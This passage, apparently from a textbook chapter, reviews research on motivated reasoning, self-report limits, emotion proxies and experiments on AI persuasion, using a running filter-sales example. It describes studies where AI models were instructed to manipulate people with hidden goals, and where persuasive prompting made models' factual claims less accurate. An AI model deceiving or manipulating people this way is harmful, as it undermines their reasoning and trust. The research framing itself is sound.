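A much larger data set can reveal less about the process. For *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of initial and revised beliefs from 377 people. (A DGP, or data-generating process, determines which message people receive.) Participants looked at a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then told them "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could revise their estimate.

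People who were nearly certain hardly moved when the assistant agreed with them, but when it contradicted them they moved more than people in the middle did. Bayesians who give every recommendation the same weight would move less when contradicted near certainty than they would from the middle. If "over 21" always doubles the odds, someone at 50% should rise by 17 points and someone at 5% by fewer than five.

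The pattern does not show that people were irrational. Someone who was sure that a face was under 21 might infer from the contradiction that they had misread the photograph, or might defer to the machine without thinking. The correct response depends on how often the assistant is right about faces that the participant gets wrong. The same pattern appeared among participants who learned the assistant's overall accuracy, but overall accuracy does not tell them how often it is right in those cases. Kovach and colleagues say that there is no unique Bayesian benchmark without further assumptions about how people think the messages arise. Two non-Bayesian formulas predicted the revisions better than a standard Bayesian-style one, but the researchers treat these formulas as descriptions of the data and do not claim to have identified the psychological process.

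Thaler had fewer than a seventh as many observations on the political topics, but could infer more about the process because a Bayesian and a motivated reasoner should respond differently to the messages. To design such a message, a researcher must specify each process precisely enough to calculate its predictions. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, observes that most theories of motivated reasoning are only verbal, and proposes a mathematical model.

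### Changing the order of ordinary information

Thaler's messages are unlike what people normally read. Little and Nunnari looked for a test that works with ordinary arguments. Their test uses the fact that a Bayesian's final belief should be the same whether they learn a party's position before or after reading an argument. But someone who wants to agree with their party can dismiss an inconvenient argument only if they know the party's position when they read it.

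In their first study, 1,500 Americans considered real ballot proposals, such as a new voting system in Colorado. Politicians from both parties had supported and opposed each proposal, so the researchers could truthfully show supporters from either party. An endorsement from a participant's own party raised support by about 12 percentage points. Participants also rated arguments that matched their initial opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. Endorsements had no more influence when people saw them first, and the data rule out an increase of more than about one point, even though many researchers would take the first two results as signs of motivated reasoning.

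In the second study, 1,500 people had to write arguments for or against a proposal, with a bonus for persuasive ones. Those assigned to argue for the proposal ended up supporting it more than those assigned to argue against it. The difference was 7.1 points when they learned their side after reading the information and 11.8 when they learned it before.

The order effect of 4.7 points is good evidence that people's task changed how they used information. It is weaker evidence that they came to believe what they wanted to, since someone who has to write a persuasive argument has a practical reason to look for useful material. Order can also matter because people remember the first and last things they read. The null result for parties does not rule out a motive that affects only prior beliefs, because changing the order cannot reveal one.

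### What an agent could do in conversation

An AI agent selling filters could try Thaler's method on Dana. It would ask for her median guess of the share of homes in her town that have lead in their water, then tell her that the real figure is higher or lower. If it used real figures, it would have to send false messages about half the time, which would be deceptive unless she had agreed to such a game.

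She would also have to believe that the source had no preference between the two messages. That is plausible for a computer program in an experiment but not for a filter company. Suppose Dana thinks the company's source is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that a dishonest one would say "higher" 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, she should put the chance that the source is honest at 36% if it says "higher" and 83% if it says "lower". An agent that assumed the messages were uninformative would mistake this justified suspicion for a strong wish that the water is clean.

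Even if Dana trusted the agent's neutrality, one answer would reveal little about her. The standard error in Thaler's experiment implies that individual trust ratings vary by very roughly 25 percentage points. An agent would need on the order of a hundred questions to detect a 9-point gap in one person, probably more than Dana would answer, so the method is suited to averages over many people. Also, a customer's answers about murder rates might not reveal how she reasons about lead.

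Changing the order of information is more practical, because the agent can do it without lying. It could tell a random half of its customers the price of a filter before they read the laboratory result, and the other half afterward. If those who saw the price first were less convinced that there was lead, a wish to avoid the expense might have affected how they read the evidence. The agent would have to ask customers about their beliefs as well as record their purchases, and make sure they all read both the price and the result. It would also have to consider more ordinary explanations, such as a high price distracting people from the result.

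Either test would cover only the first part of the process that leads to a purchase. Thaler measured beliefs, and Little and Nunnari measured voting intentions, so neither experiment shows how much a distorted belief changed anyone's behavior.

### Whether wanting a conclusion is a form of affect

A motive is different from an emotion. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* defines motivated reasoning as weighting evidence according to some goal other than forming an accurate belief. In politics, the goal is to hold the beliefs associated with one's own side. The definition does not mention feelings, and someone could pursue this goal calmly. Qiao created a motive with a pay difference of about 13 cents per round, which probably stirred little emotion.

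A second set of experiments tested whether news can distort people's reasoning just by making them feel better. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2022) used the same method with more than 1,500 people and topics such as infant mortality and the survival of children with leukemia. Participants trusted good news 0.2 points less than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7, and there was no sign that optimists and pessimists were canceling each other out. In the same research, participants trusted news that suited their party 5.3 points more than news that did not, and news that they had done better than expected 8.5 points more than news that they had done worse.

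In separate surveys of 470 people, most expected all three kinds of good news to make people happier, but expected only the political and personal kinds to distort their reasoning. The research therefore separates wanting to hold a belief from merely being cheered by it. But the surveys measured what people expected others to feel, not what participants felt when they read the messages. A sentence about leukemia survival rates may produce a much weaker feeling than a message about one's own test score. The result also concerns feeling better or worse in general, so it provides little evidence about anger or fear.

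Fear can counteract wishful thinking. Most customers want their water to be clean, so wishful thinking should make them doubt a report of lead, but a frightening picture may make the same report more convincing. If Thaler's method showed that customers trusted "higher" and "lower" equally, they might be reasoning as Bayesians, or their fear and wishful thinking might be cancelling each other out.

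To find out whether an emotion contributes to a gap in trust, a researcher could ask everyone for a median guess about lead, calm a random half of them with a procedure unrelated to water, and then show the messages. If the calmer group's trust in "higher" fell relative to its trust in "lower", fear had probably been making reports of lead more convincing. The researcher would also need to check that the procedure had made people less afraid.

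## Self-reports, emotional expression and mental states inferred by language models

The simplest way to check whether a procedure has made people less afraid is to ask them. A researcher could also watch their faces, measure how much they sweat, or have a language model read what they write. Each method gives a proxy for the person's mental state. A useful proxy changes when that state changes, but not just because the message changes.

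### Asking people why they acted

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes that lead to their judgments and choices. When asked why they did something, people pick a cause that seems plausible. They are often right, but only because the real cause happens to be plausible, and a stranger could have given the same answer.

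In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon". Memorizing these pairs doubled how often they later gave related answers, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. About a third agreed that the word pairs had probably influenced them. However, for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than the word pairs could have affected.

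People also reported being influenced by things that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a graphic description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the extract, yet 86% of those who read the description said it increased the impact. A filter buyer who says the picture of the worried parent was frightening may likewise be relying on a general belief about such pictures. The answer would then reflect the message's content, even if the buyer had felt no fear.

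The most systematic test was a study by Nisbett and Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson describe. Participants read a job application in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who had not read the application guessed how facts like these would influence someone.

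| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with the measured effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, and the observers were just as accurate about it (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

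These correlations compare group averages for only five facts, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader correctly reported how it affected them. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, and an observer who guessed "no effect" would seem to know as much as the readers. Critics who reanalyzed the study found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

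The company may not need anyone's reasons if it asks Dana how anxious she is and leaves the causal question to the mediation analysis. But even reports of a present emotion can fail to match behavior. In a 1967 experiment by Valins and Ray that Nisbett and Wilson cite, people with a fear of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. It sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but not when they saw a snake. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds were not their heartbeat, yet they did not say they were less afraid of snakes. Perhaps their fear had decreased without their noticing, which would make the self-report a poor proxy. Or perhaps something other than fear had changed their behavior, in which case fear was not the mediator.

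### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people would notice if someone reversed their choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

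Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes those who said afterward that they had noticed something. Some participants justified the choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, so some memory of it had survived. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of switched and unswitched choices. In a later experiment with jam and tea, people detected no more than a third of the switches.

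This effect, called choice blindness, shows that people can sincerely explain choices they did not make. Their explanations of choices they did make may still be correct, but the company can't judge a customer's explanation by how confident or emotional it sounds. The effect also suggests that people can fit their explanations to whatever outcome they believe they chose, so a customer who has just bought a filter may remember having worried about lead even if they hadn't.

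### When people do know their reasons

People seem to know much more about their reasons when they compare products feature by feature. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, using a table of nine features for each home. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. For the typical participant, the correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. On average, 147 experts on decision making predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

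Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they inferred the weights. These observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so participants knew something about their own choices that observers could not work out. Participants were worse at identifying the method they had used, such as relying on a single feature. Between 35% and 47% got it right, compared with 17% by chance.

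The conditions favored self-knowledge, since the table listed every relevant feature and participants were told to pay attention to how they chose. Morris and colleagues did not test whether people can tell that a subtle visual cue has changed their weights, but they suggest it as a next step. This ability matters most for persuasion. Dana may know that safety matters more to her than price without realizing that a picture made it matter more. The company could detect such a change by asking separate random groups about their weights after each message. If the weight on safety was higher after the new message, the message probably raised it, even if no one noticed. The same limits apply to the reasons participants give in studies of persuasive AI.

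### Faces and bodies

Facial expressions and bodily changes do not depend on people's theories about themselves, but they are only loosely connected to particular emotions. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on whether expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise are reliable, meaning that they usually appear when the emotion does, and specific, meaning that they rarely appear otherwise.

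The largest cited analysis combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, and its intensity correlated at 0.31 with the measure of emotion. An earlier analysis of 37 articles found that expected expressions appeared more often than chance for every emotion it tested except fear. Most studies did not report how often an expression appeared without the emotion, so there is no overall estimate of specificity. Without one, an observer cannot use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely someone with a fearful expression is to be afraid.

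The correlation of 0.31 may understate how closely faces follow emotions, because researchers have to compare the face with another error-prone measure. If people's self-reports correlated at 0.6 with their actual emotion, and the errors in the reports were unrelated to the face, the face would correlate at about 0.5 with the emotion. Barrett and colleagues point out that every available standard depends on the judgment of the participant, an observer or the researcher.

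Expressions also depend on other people. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled in the way that psychologists associate with genuine happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Similarly, a customer on a video call might look worried out of politeness because the sales agent looks worried.

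A proxy as weak as a facial expression can still satisfy the two-proxy theorem's conditions, but small violations then cause large errors. Suppose 22% of anxious customers and 11% of calm ones look fearful, and the company uses this expression as W in the second trial. The purchase rates are 90% among anxious customers and 30% among calm ones, so the two bridge values must differ by 0.6/0.11, or about 5.5. If the old message also makes an extra 1% of customers look fearful for a reason other than anxiety, the estimated effect through anxiety will be wrong by about 5.5 percentage points. With the worried replies in the original example, the same disturbance would cause an error of only 0.9 points.

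Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, is harder to fake but no easier to interpret. Barrett and colleagues report that it can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and that it also rises with other emotions. They found no bodily measure or combination of measures that consistently distinguished one emotion from another. Studies often find a pattern that seems to separate anger from fear, but other studies fail to replicate it, even with the same methods.

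Observers' skill at reading faces may partly reflect what a culture teaches about emotion. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) found little evidence that the Hadza of northern Tanzania see the supposedly universal emotions in faces. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) found that context also matters. Actors posed for photographs based on detailed scenarios, and people judged the emotions differently when they could read the scenario as well as see the face. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. But when researchers tried to make people afraid, rather than asking actors to pose fear, the expected face was no more common than chance.

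### Voices and written words

A model trained on observers' labels may predict what observers would say without predicting what the speaker felt. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested such models against speakers' own reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the models scored about 0.3 for valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and about 0 for activation (how energized the person feels). Fear and sadness are both unpleasant and differ mainly in activation, so a model with these scores could hardly tell them apart. The valence score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the content was personally significant to the speaker. A model might therefore judge valence more accurately for a parent discussing lead in a child's drinking water than for someone discussing an advertisement.

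Emotions are also hard to infer from written posts. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labeled the emotions in their own posts using a list of 28 labels. Five language models and several human readers then labeled the same posts. Averaged over the labels, 38% of the models' labels matched the writer's, and the models found half of the emotions that writers had named. Human readers' labels matched about as often, but they found only 24% to 29% of the emotions that writers had named. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer did slightly better than others.

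The standard in this study was the emotion that authors thought their own posts *expressed*, not the emotion they felt while writing. They sometimes labeled a post months after writing it. An author who wrote a cheerful post while anxious could correctly label it "joy".

### What language models infer from a described situation

Language models do much better when a story states what someone wants and believes. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,280 questions built from 20 background stories. In one story, Amy is applying to two colleges. Versions of the story differ in which college she wants, whether she thinks she can influence the decision, and which college accepts her. These facts determine how she should feel, and in some versions a picture shows her expression. Each question leaves out one fact, which the reader must infer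 from the rest. The questions therefore test inferences about goals and beliefs as well as emotions.

The researchers put the questions to 567 people and to versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, and counted the majority's answer as correct. In the stories about goals and control, the average person chose the majority's emotion from four options 64% of the time, and Claude 62%. On whether the character felt in control, Claude agreed with the majority 87% of the time and the average person 73%. Claude did worse than people at inferring whether a character considered an outcome safe (61% compared with 70%). Asking the models to reason step by step raised agreement by about seven points overall.

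A score above the human average means that the model predicted the majority's answer better than a typical person did. It doesn't mean that the model identified Amy's actual feelings, since Amy is fictional and has none. Scores also depend heavily on which answer counts as correct. Gandhi and colleagues had used psychological theory to assign an emotion to each story before collecting any answers. In the stories about safety and surprise, people agreed with the majority 69% of the time but with the theory only 41% of the time.

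The language models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well score higher. But a higher score against the same standard would still measure agreement with the majority.

### Why agreement does not establish the cause

Suppose a language model reads the filter company's new message, sees that Dana bought a filter and concludes that she bought it out of fear. Most people would probably agree, because the message shows a worried parent. They would agree whether people bought filters because they accepted the evidence, as in model 1 of the first trial, or because they were anxious, as in model 2, so their agreement does not help distinguish the two.

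Dana's agreement might not settle the matter either. In the study of the job application, participants and observers largely agreed about what makes an applicant likable, yet the participants' reports correlated negatively with the measured effects. A language model that had learned the same popular theories from human writing could agree with both groups and be wrong in the same way. Gandhi and colleagues' questions would not reveal this error because they cover what a character feels or believes, but not whether that state caused an action.

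A better test could use Nisbett and Bellows's design. The company would randomly include or omit the picture and the laboratory result, measure how each affects purchases, and have a language model predict those effects from the messages and the customers' replies. This would show whether the model can identify which parts of a message affect purchases, but not whether it can identify the mental states involved. To test that, the company would again have to calm a random half of its customers, without giving the model the group assignments. The model's anxiety scores should then be lower for the calmed customers. If the model attributes purchases to anxiety but the calmed customers buy just as often, its explanation is probably wrong. El-Tawil, Li, Gandhi and their colleagues compared models with self-reports or majority opinion, not with a state that an experimenter had induced.

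### Finding two proxies with unrelated errors

The two-proxy theorem requires that, among equally anxious people, the errors in the two proxies are unrelated. A self-report and a language model's reading of the same customer's messages are unlikely to meet this condition. A customer who assumes that a frightening picture must have frightened them will say so in both. Hiding the picture from the language model would not remove this shared error, because the customer has still seen it. Face and voice may also have related errors, because a customer who wants to seem concerned can change both.

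Pairing a self-report with skin conductance is more promising because their errors mostly have different sources. People may misjudge their feelings or choose the wrong word for them, while skin conductance varies with things like room temperature and physical effort. But a shocking picture could make someone sweat from surprise, and they might then report the surprise as anxiety. Measuring skin conductance a few minutes later, while everyone does the same unrelated task, would give the surprise time to fade. Anger at the water supplier might last longer, and if it raised both proxies, the calculation would recover a mixture of anger and anxiety.

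The company should also ask customers about their anxiety before they decide whether to buy, so that they cannot adjust their answers to fit the purchase. The question itself might make people anxious, but the company could check whether asking affects sales by asking only a random half of customers.

Nobody can directly test whether the errors are unrelated, because that would require finding people who are equally anxious. The company could add a third proxy, such as facial expression, and repeat the calculation with each pair. If the results clearly differed, at least one pair would violate the theorem's conditions. Even if the results matched, all three proxies might still be affected by anger.

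## Experiments that vary what a persuasive AI says

Researchers can't easily observe a customer's state of mind, but they can change the instructions given to an AI model. They can tell it to argue without facts or to announce its purpose, then compare the results across thousands of conversations. Several large experiments since 2025 have used this method to study why AI models are persuasive. The results reveal a good deal about which content changes beliefs and actions, but much less about the mental process through which it does so.

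### Removing one feature at a time

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. American adults described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why. A language model condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had three rounds of conversation with a GPT-4 model and rated the sentence again. The first study analyzed 1,290 people whose first rating was 50 or above, each randomly assigned to one of eight versions of the conversation.

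| Version | What was different | Average fall in belief (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | The AI argued against the theory with facts and reasons | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | The AI's instructions were to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI kept its replies as short as it could | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Open purpose | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
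| General statement | The rated sentence left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Participants gave the first rating before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the no-facts version clearly differed from the baseline. After adjustment for initial belief, it reduced belief by 7.2 points less than the baseline did (95% range 2.8 to 11.4).

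The similar results for the other versions are weaker evidence. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 6 to 7 points, or 53% to 63% of the baseline effect, so it would probably have missed a feature responsible for a quarter of the effect. The uncertainty also varies by version. Telling people about the AI's purpose could have reduced the effect by up to about 6 points, more than half of it, whereas shortening the replies is unlikely to have reduced it by more than 1.5.

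The second study, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was needed to reduce belief. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's reasons, and by only 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a 95% range of 58% to 101%. A back-and-forth exchange may therefore help, but most of the effect occurs without it.

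### What else changed when the facts disappeared

The no-facts instructions ruled out counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and every other strategy based on reason, so the AI turned to stories and feelings. Costello and colleagues had another language model rate the first message of each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, which they combined into five groups. Compared with the baseline, the no-facts messages scored 1.9 standard deviations lower on facts and evidence and 1.8 higher on stories and metaphors. Appeals to empathy appeared in 91% of the no-facts messages and 54% of the baseline messages. In these appeals, the AI mostly asked participants to think about the people caught up in the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks.

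The smaller effect could therefore be due to the missing facts, the missing reasoning or the added stories. Some participants seem to have found the replies evasive. When participants explained their reactions, 24% in this version complained that the AI was off topic or superficial, compared with 4% in the other versions. Researchers could separate these possibilities by varying facts and stories independently, including a version with plenty of both.

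Costello and colleagues tried to separate them statistically. Belief fell about 5 points more in conversations that scored one standard deviation higher on facts and evidence, while stories had no clear association with the size of the drop. But the same model implies that the changes in strategy should have made the no-facts version 16 points less effective, when it was actually 8 points less effective. The other 8 points appear in the model as an unexplained gain. The no-facts conversations were so unlike the others that the calculation mostly extrapolates beyond the data. It also treats the AI's strategy as the mediator, so even a perfect version would describe the message rather than what happened in the participant's mind.

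Across 1,963 conversations from both studies, however, an extra specific factual claim, such as a date or a measurement, made no difference to belief on average. Effects were larger in conversations with a larger share of logical arguments, such as the argument that a faked moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. This pattern does not establish that logic was more persuasive than detail, because the AI's choice of arguments was not random and depended partly on the theory and on what the participant wrote.

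Participants' own accounts also suggest that the evidence persuaded them. Among those whose belief had fallen, the most common answers were that the AI had given them facts and argued logically, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. Among all participants, persuaded or not, 34.5% praised the AI's facts or logic in the versions that allowed facts, compared with 5.2% in the no-facts version. But people are often poor judges of what influenced them, and the question asked what they had found persuasive in "the AI's comments". Someone reassured by a confident, patient reply could easily answer by naming the facts in it.

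### More claims, more persuasion

Other experiments also link persuasion to information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. They gave the models one of eight instructions at random. Models told to supply facts and evidence changed opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only "Be as persuasive as you can". Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences through sympathetic listening, were less persuasive than the basic one.

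Instructions that produced more checkable claims also tended to produce larger changes of opinion. The average correlation was 0.76, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 0.05 to 0.99. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

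A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), limited the flow of information directly. AI models normally wrote 294 words per reply almost at once, and changed opinions by about 4 points more than elite debaters who had practiced against them. When the researchers restricted the AI to about 55 words per reply at a human pace, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, lost about 30% of its effect, and no longer had an advantage over the debaters. In the conspiracy study, the concise version made only a third fewer claims than the baseline, and its effect was not detectably smaller. The two results are compatible if a few well-chosen arguments produce most of the effect and further ones add a little.

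The debater study also shows why the number of claims is such weak evidence about the mental process. Hackenburg and colleagues list three explanations that fit their data. Each claim might persuade a little, or more claims might raise the chance of including an argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, which wouldn't require them to follow any of the arguments.

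### Changing minds and getting people to act

The filter company wants people to buy, and the best method for changing beliefs may not be the best for changing actions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real petitions, which participants could sign with their name and email address. In the first study, 8,000 people talked with an AI about either a cause, such as nuclear disarmament, or an unrelated subject. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. A second study of 9,950 people compared eight strategies and found an average increase of 19.7 points.

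The conversations that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Conditions in which people said they had learned more had larger effects on support (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but not on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

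These correlations are imprecise because there are so few conditions. For a correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Comparing strategies also can't reveal the effect of anything they all share. Even the strategy that increased signing the least, information about the issue, raised it by 16.2 points, over 80% of the average for all eight. Something common to every conversation, such as a polite request or several minutes spent thinking about the cause, may have produced most of the signatures.

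The two effects also occurred mainly in different people. Support rose most among participants who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose most among those who had. For example, a customer who already believes there is lead in the water may buy a filter simply because someone asks them to. That purchase requires no new belief or emotion, so an analyst who must divide every effect between inference and affect will misclassify it.

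Information can also accompany large effects on what people do. In the debater study's final experiment, an AI instructed to explain what donations achieve competed with professional fundraisers. People could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to a fundraiser. Because the AI used only one strategy, the experiment does not show that the information caused the larger donations. Afterward, donors and nondonors rated the AI above the fundraisers on all 14 questions about how it had influenced them, including those about emotion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, which would make them poor evidence about any particular route of influence.

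### Counting manipulative cues

If fear and guilt are effective routes of influence, an AI that appeals to them more often should influence people more. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants faced a decision about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them toward one option. In one condition, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only this goal and instructed it not to deceive or invent facts.

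The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. In the policy conversations, a language model judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the AI was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs on policy questions or acted on them. Instructions to manipulate did have a larger effect on one measure of belief in the investment task and on another in the supplement task.

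Individual cues also gave mixed results. Participants were less likely to agree with the AI's position or act on it in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it disparaged other people or sowed doubt about the participant's surroundings. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the AI may have started appealing to fear when a participant was already resisting.

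A threefold difference in cues may also be a smaller change than it seems. Even under manipulative instructions, about 70% of replies contained none of the eight cues, so participants in both conditions read mostly ordinary arguments. Two conditions can also be equally successful through different processes, as models 1 and 2 of the filter trial show.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that circumvents a person's ability to reason, but their judge has access only to the text. The statement "Your child could be drinking lead" appeals to fear, but it may also be true and relevant. Whether it bypassed a reader's reasoning depends on how that reader processed it.

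### From the message to the mind

Suppose the filter company runs its own no-facts trial. It takes the laboratory result out of the new message, and purchases fall from 50% to 20%. At least three accounts fit:

- Customers followed the evidence, concluded that their water probably contained lead and bought a filter.
- Customers did not follow the evidence, but took the figures as a sign that the company knew its subject, and did what it recommended.
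- The figures frightened customers. "Fifteen micrograms per liter" can sound alarming to someone who has no idea how much is safe.

Removing the result removes the evidence, the sign of expertise and the source of alarm at once. In the conspiracy study, facts might have worked through relief instead of alarm. A person who fears a secret world government may be relieved to hear a dull explanation, which could make it easier to accept.

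The second account partly involves inference. People who cannot check the figures may reasonably treat a detailed case as evidence that its author is well informed. The strength of this evidence depends on who supplies the detail. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that increased the number of claims tended to make them less accurate, so listeners who relied on detail were relying on poor evidence.

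Several findings bear on the choice between these accounts, though none settles it:

| Finding | What it counts against | Why it is not decisive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conspiracy dialogues worked even on people with low trust in AI, though less well | Deference to AI as the whole explanation | People may defer to a detailed case whoever presents it |
| Belief fell about as much when people thought they were talking to a human expert | Deference to AI in particular | A human expert is also an authority |
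| Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive in the debater study | The idea that people checked the claims | People can reason carefully from premises they wrongly accept |
| AI's effects did not fade faster than those of human persuaders | The idea that people accepted the AI's rapid claims with less thought | After 5 to 10 months, 86% of the AI's effect had gone anyway |

A better test would change the relevance of the evidence but keep its appearance. The company could report the same figures from the same laboratory in the same words, but say that the water tested came either from the customer's own supply or from a distant town's separate supply. Customers who follow the evidence should discount the distant result, while those who respond only to precise figures should react to both results in the same way. Costello and colleagues propose a similar program, in which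 researchers would separately vary the selection, specificity, sources and personalization of facts.

Even this would not rule out emotion, because a result from a customer's own tap is more frightening as well as more relevant, and the fear could be causing the purchase. To find out, the company has to change how frightened customers are.

### What an experiment on the mediator requires

The political scientists John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha (2010), in *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?*, welcome experiments that manipulate a mediator but warn that they are harder than they seem, partly because it is difficult to change one mediator without changing others. For example, one of the eight petition strategies instructs the AI to "activate emotion", but this instruction also changes which arguments the AI chooses, how long it talks and what the participant learns. A difference in signatures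 between that strategy and another is therefore not an estimate of the effect of emotion.

A second difficulty is that a procedure may work on only some of the people the message affected. A breathing exercise might calm customers whom the message made slightly uneasy but not those it terrified. The company would then learn how mild unease affects purchases, but terror may affect them very differently.

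Third, people differ in ways that make averages misleading. Suppose the new message frightens half the audience, but fear never affects what these people buy. The other half would buy a filter only if frightened, but the message leaves them calm. In experiments, the message would raise the share of frightened people by 50 percentage points, and frightening everyone would raise purchases by 50 points. Multiplying these two effects implies that the message raises purchases by 25 points through fear, although its true effect through fear is zero.

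*Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms* (Kosuke Imai, Dustin Tingley and Teppei Yamamoto, 2013) describes designs that require fewer assumptions. In the parallel design, researchers randomly divide participants between two experiments. In the first, they assign only the message and let the mediator respond naturally, which gives the total effect of the message. In the second, they assign both the message and the level of the mediator, which gives the effect that remains when the mediator cannot respond. If the message's remaining effect on each person is the same at every level of the mediator, subtracting the second effect from the first gives the effect through the mediator.

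The second filter trial, in which 25% of people bought under the old message and 72% under the new one, shows why that condition matters. Suppose the parallel experiment gives these purchase rates:

| | Everyone kept calm | Everyone made anxious | Anxiety left alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old message | 15% | 65% | 25% |
| New message | 30% | 90% | 72% |
| Effect of the new message | 15 points | 25 points | 47 points |

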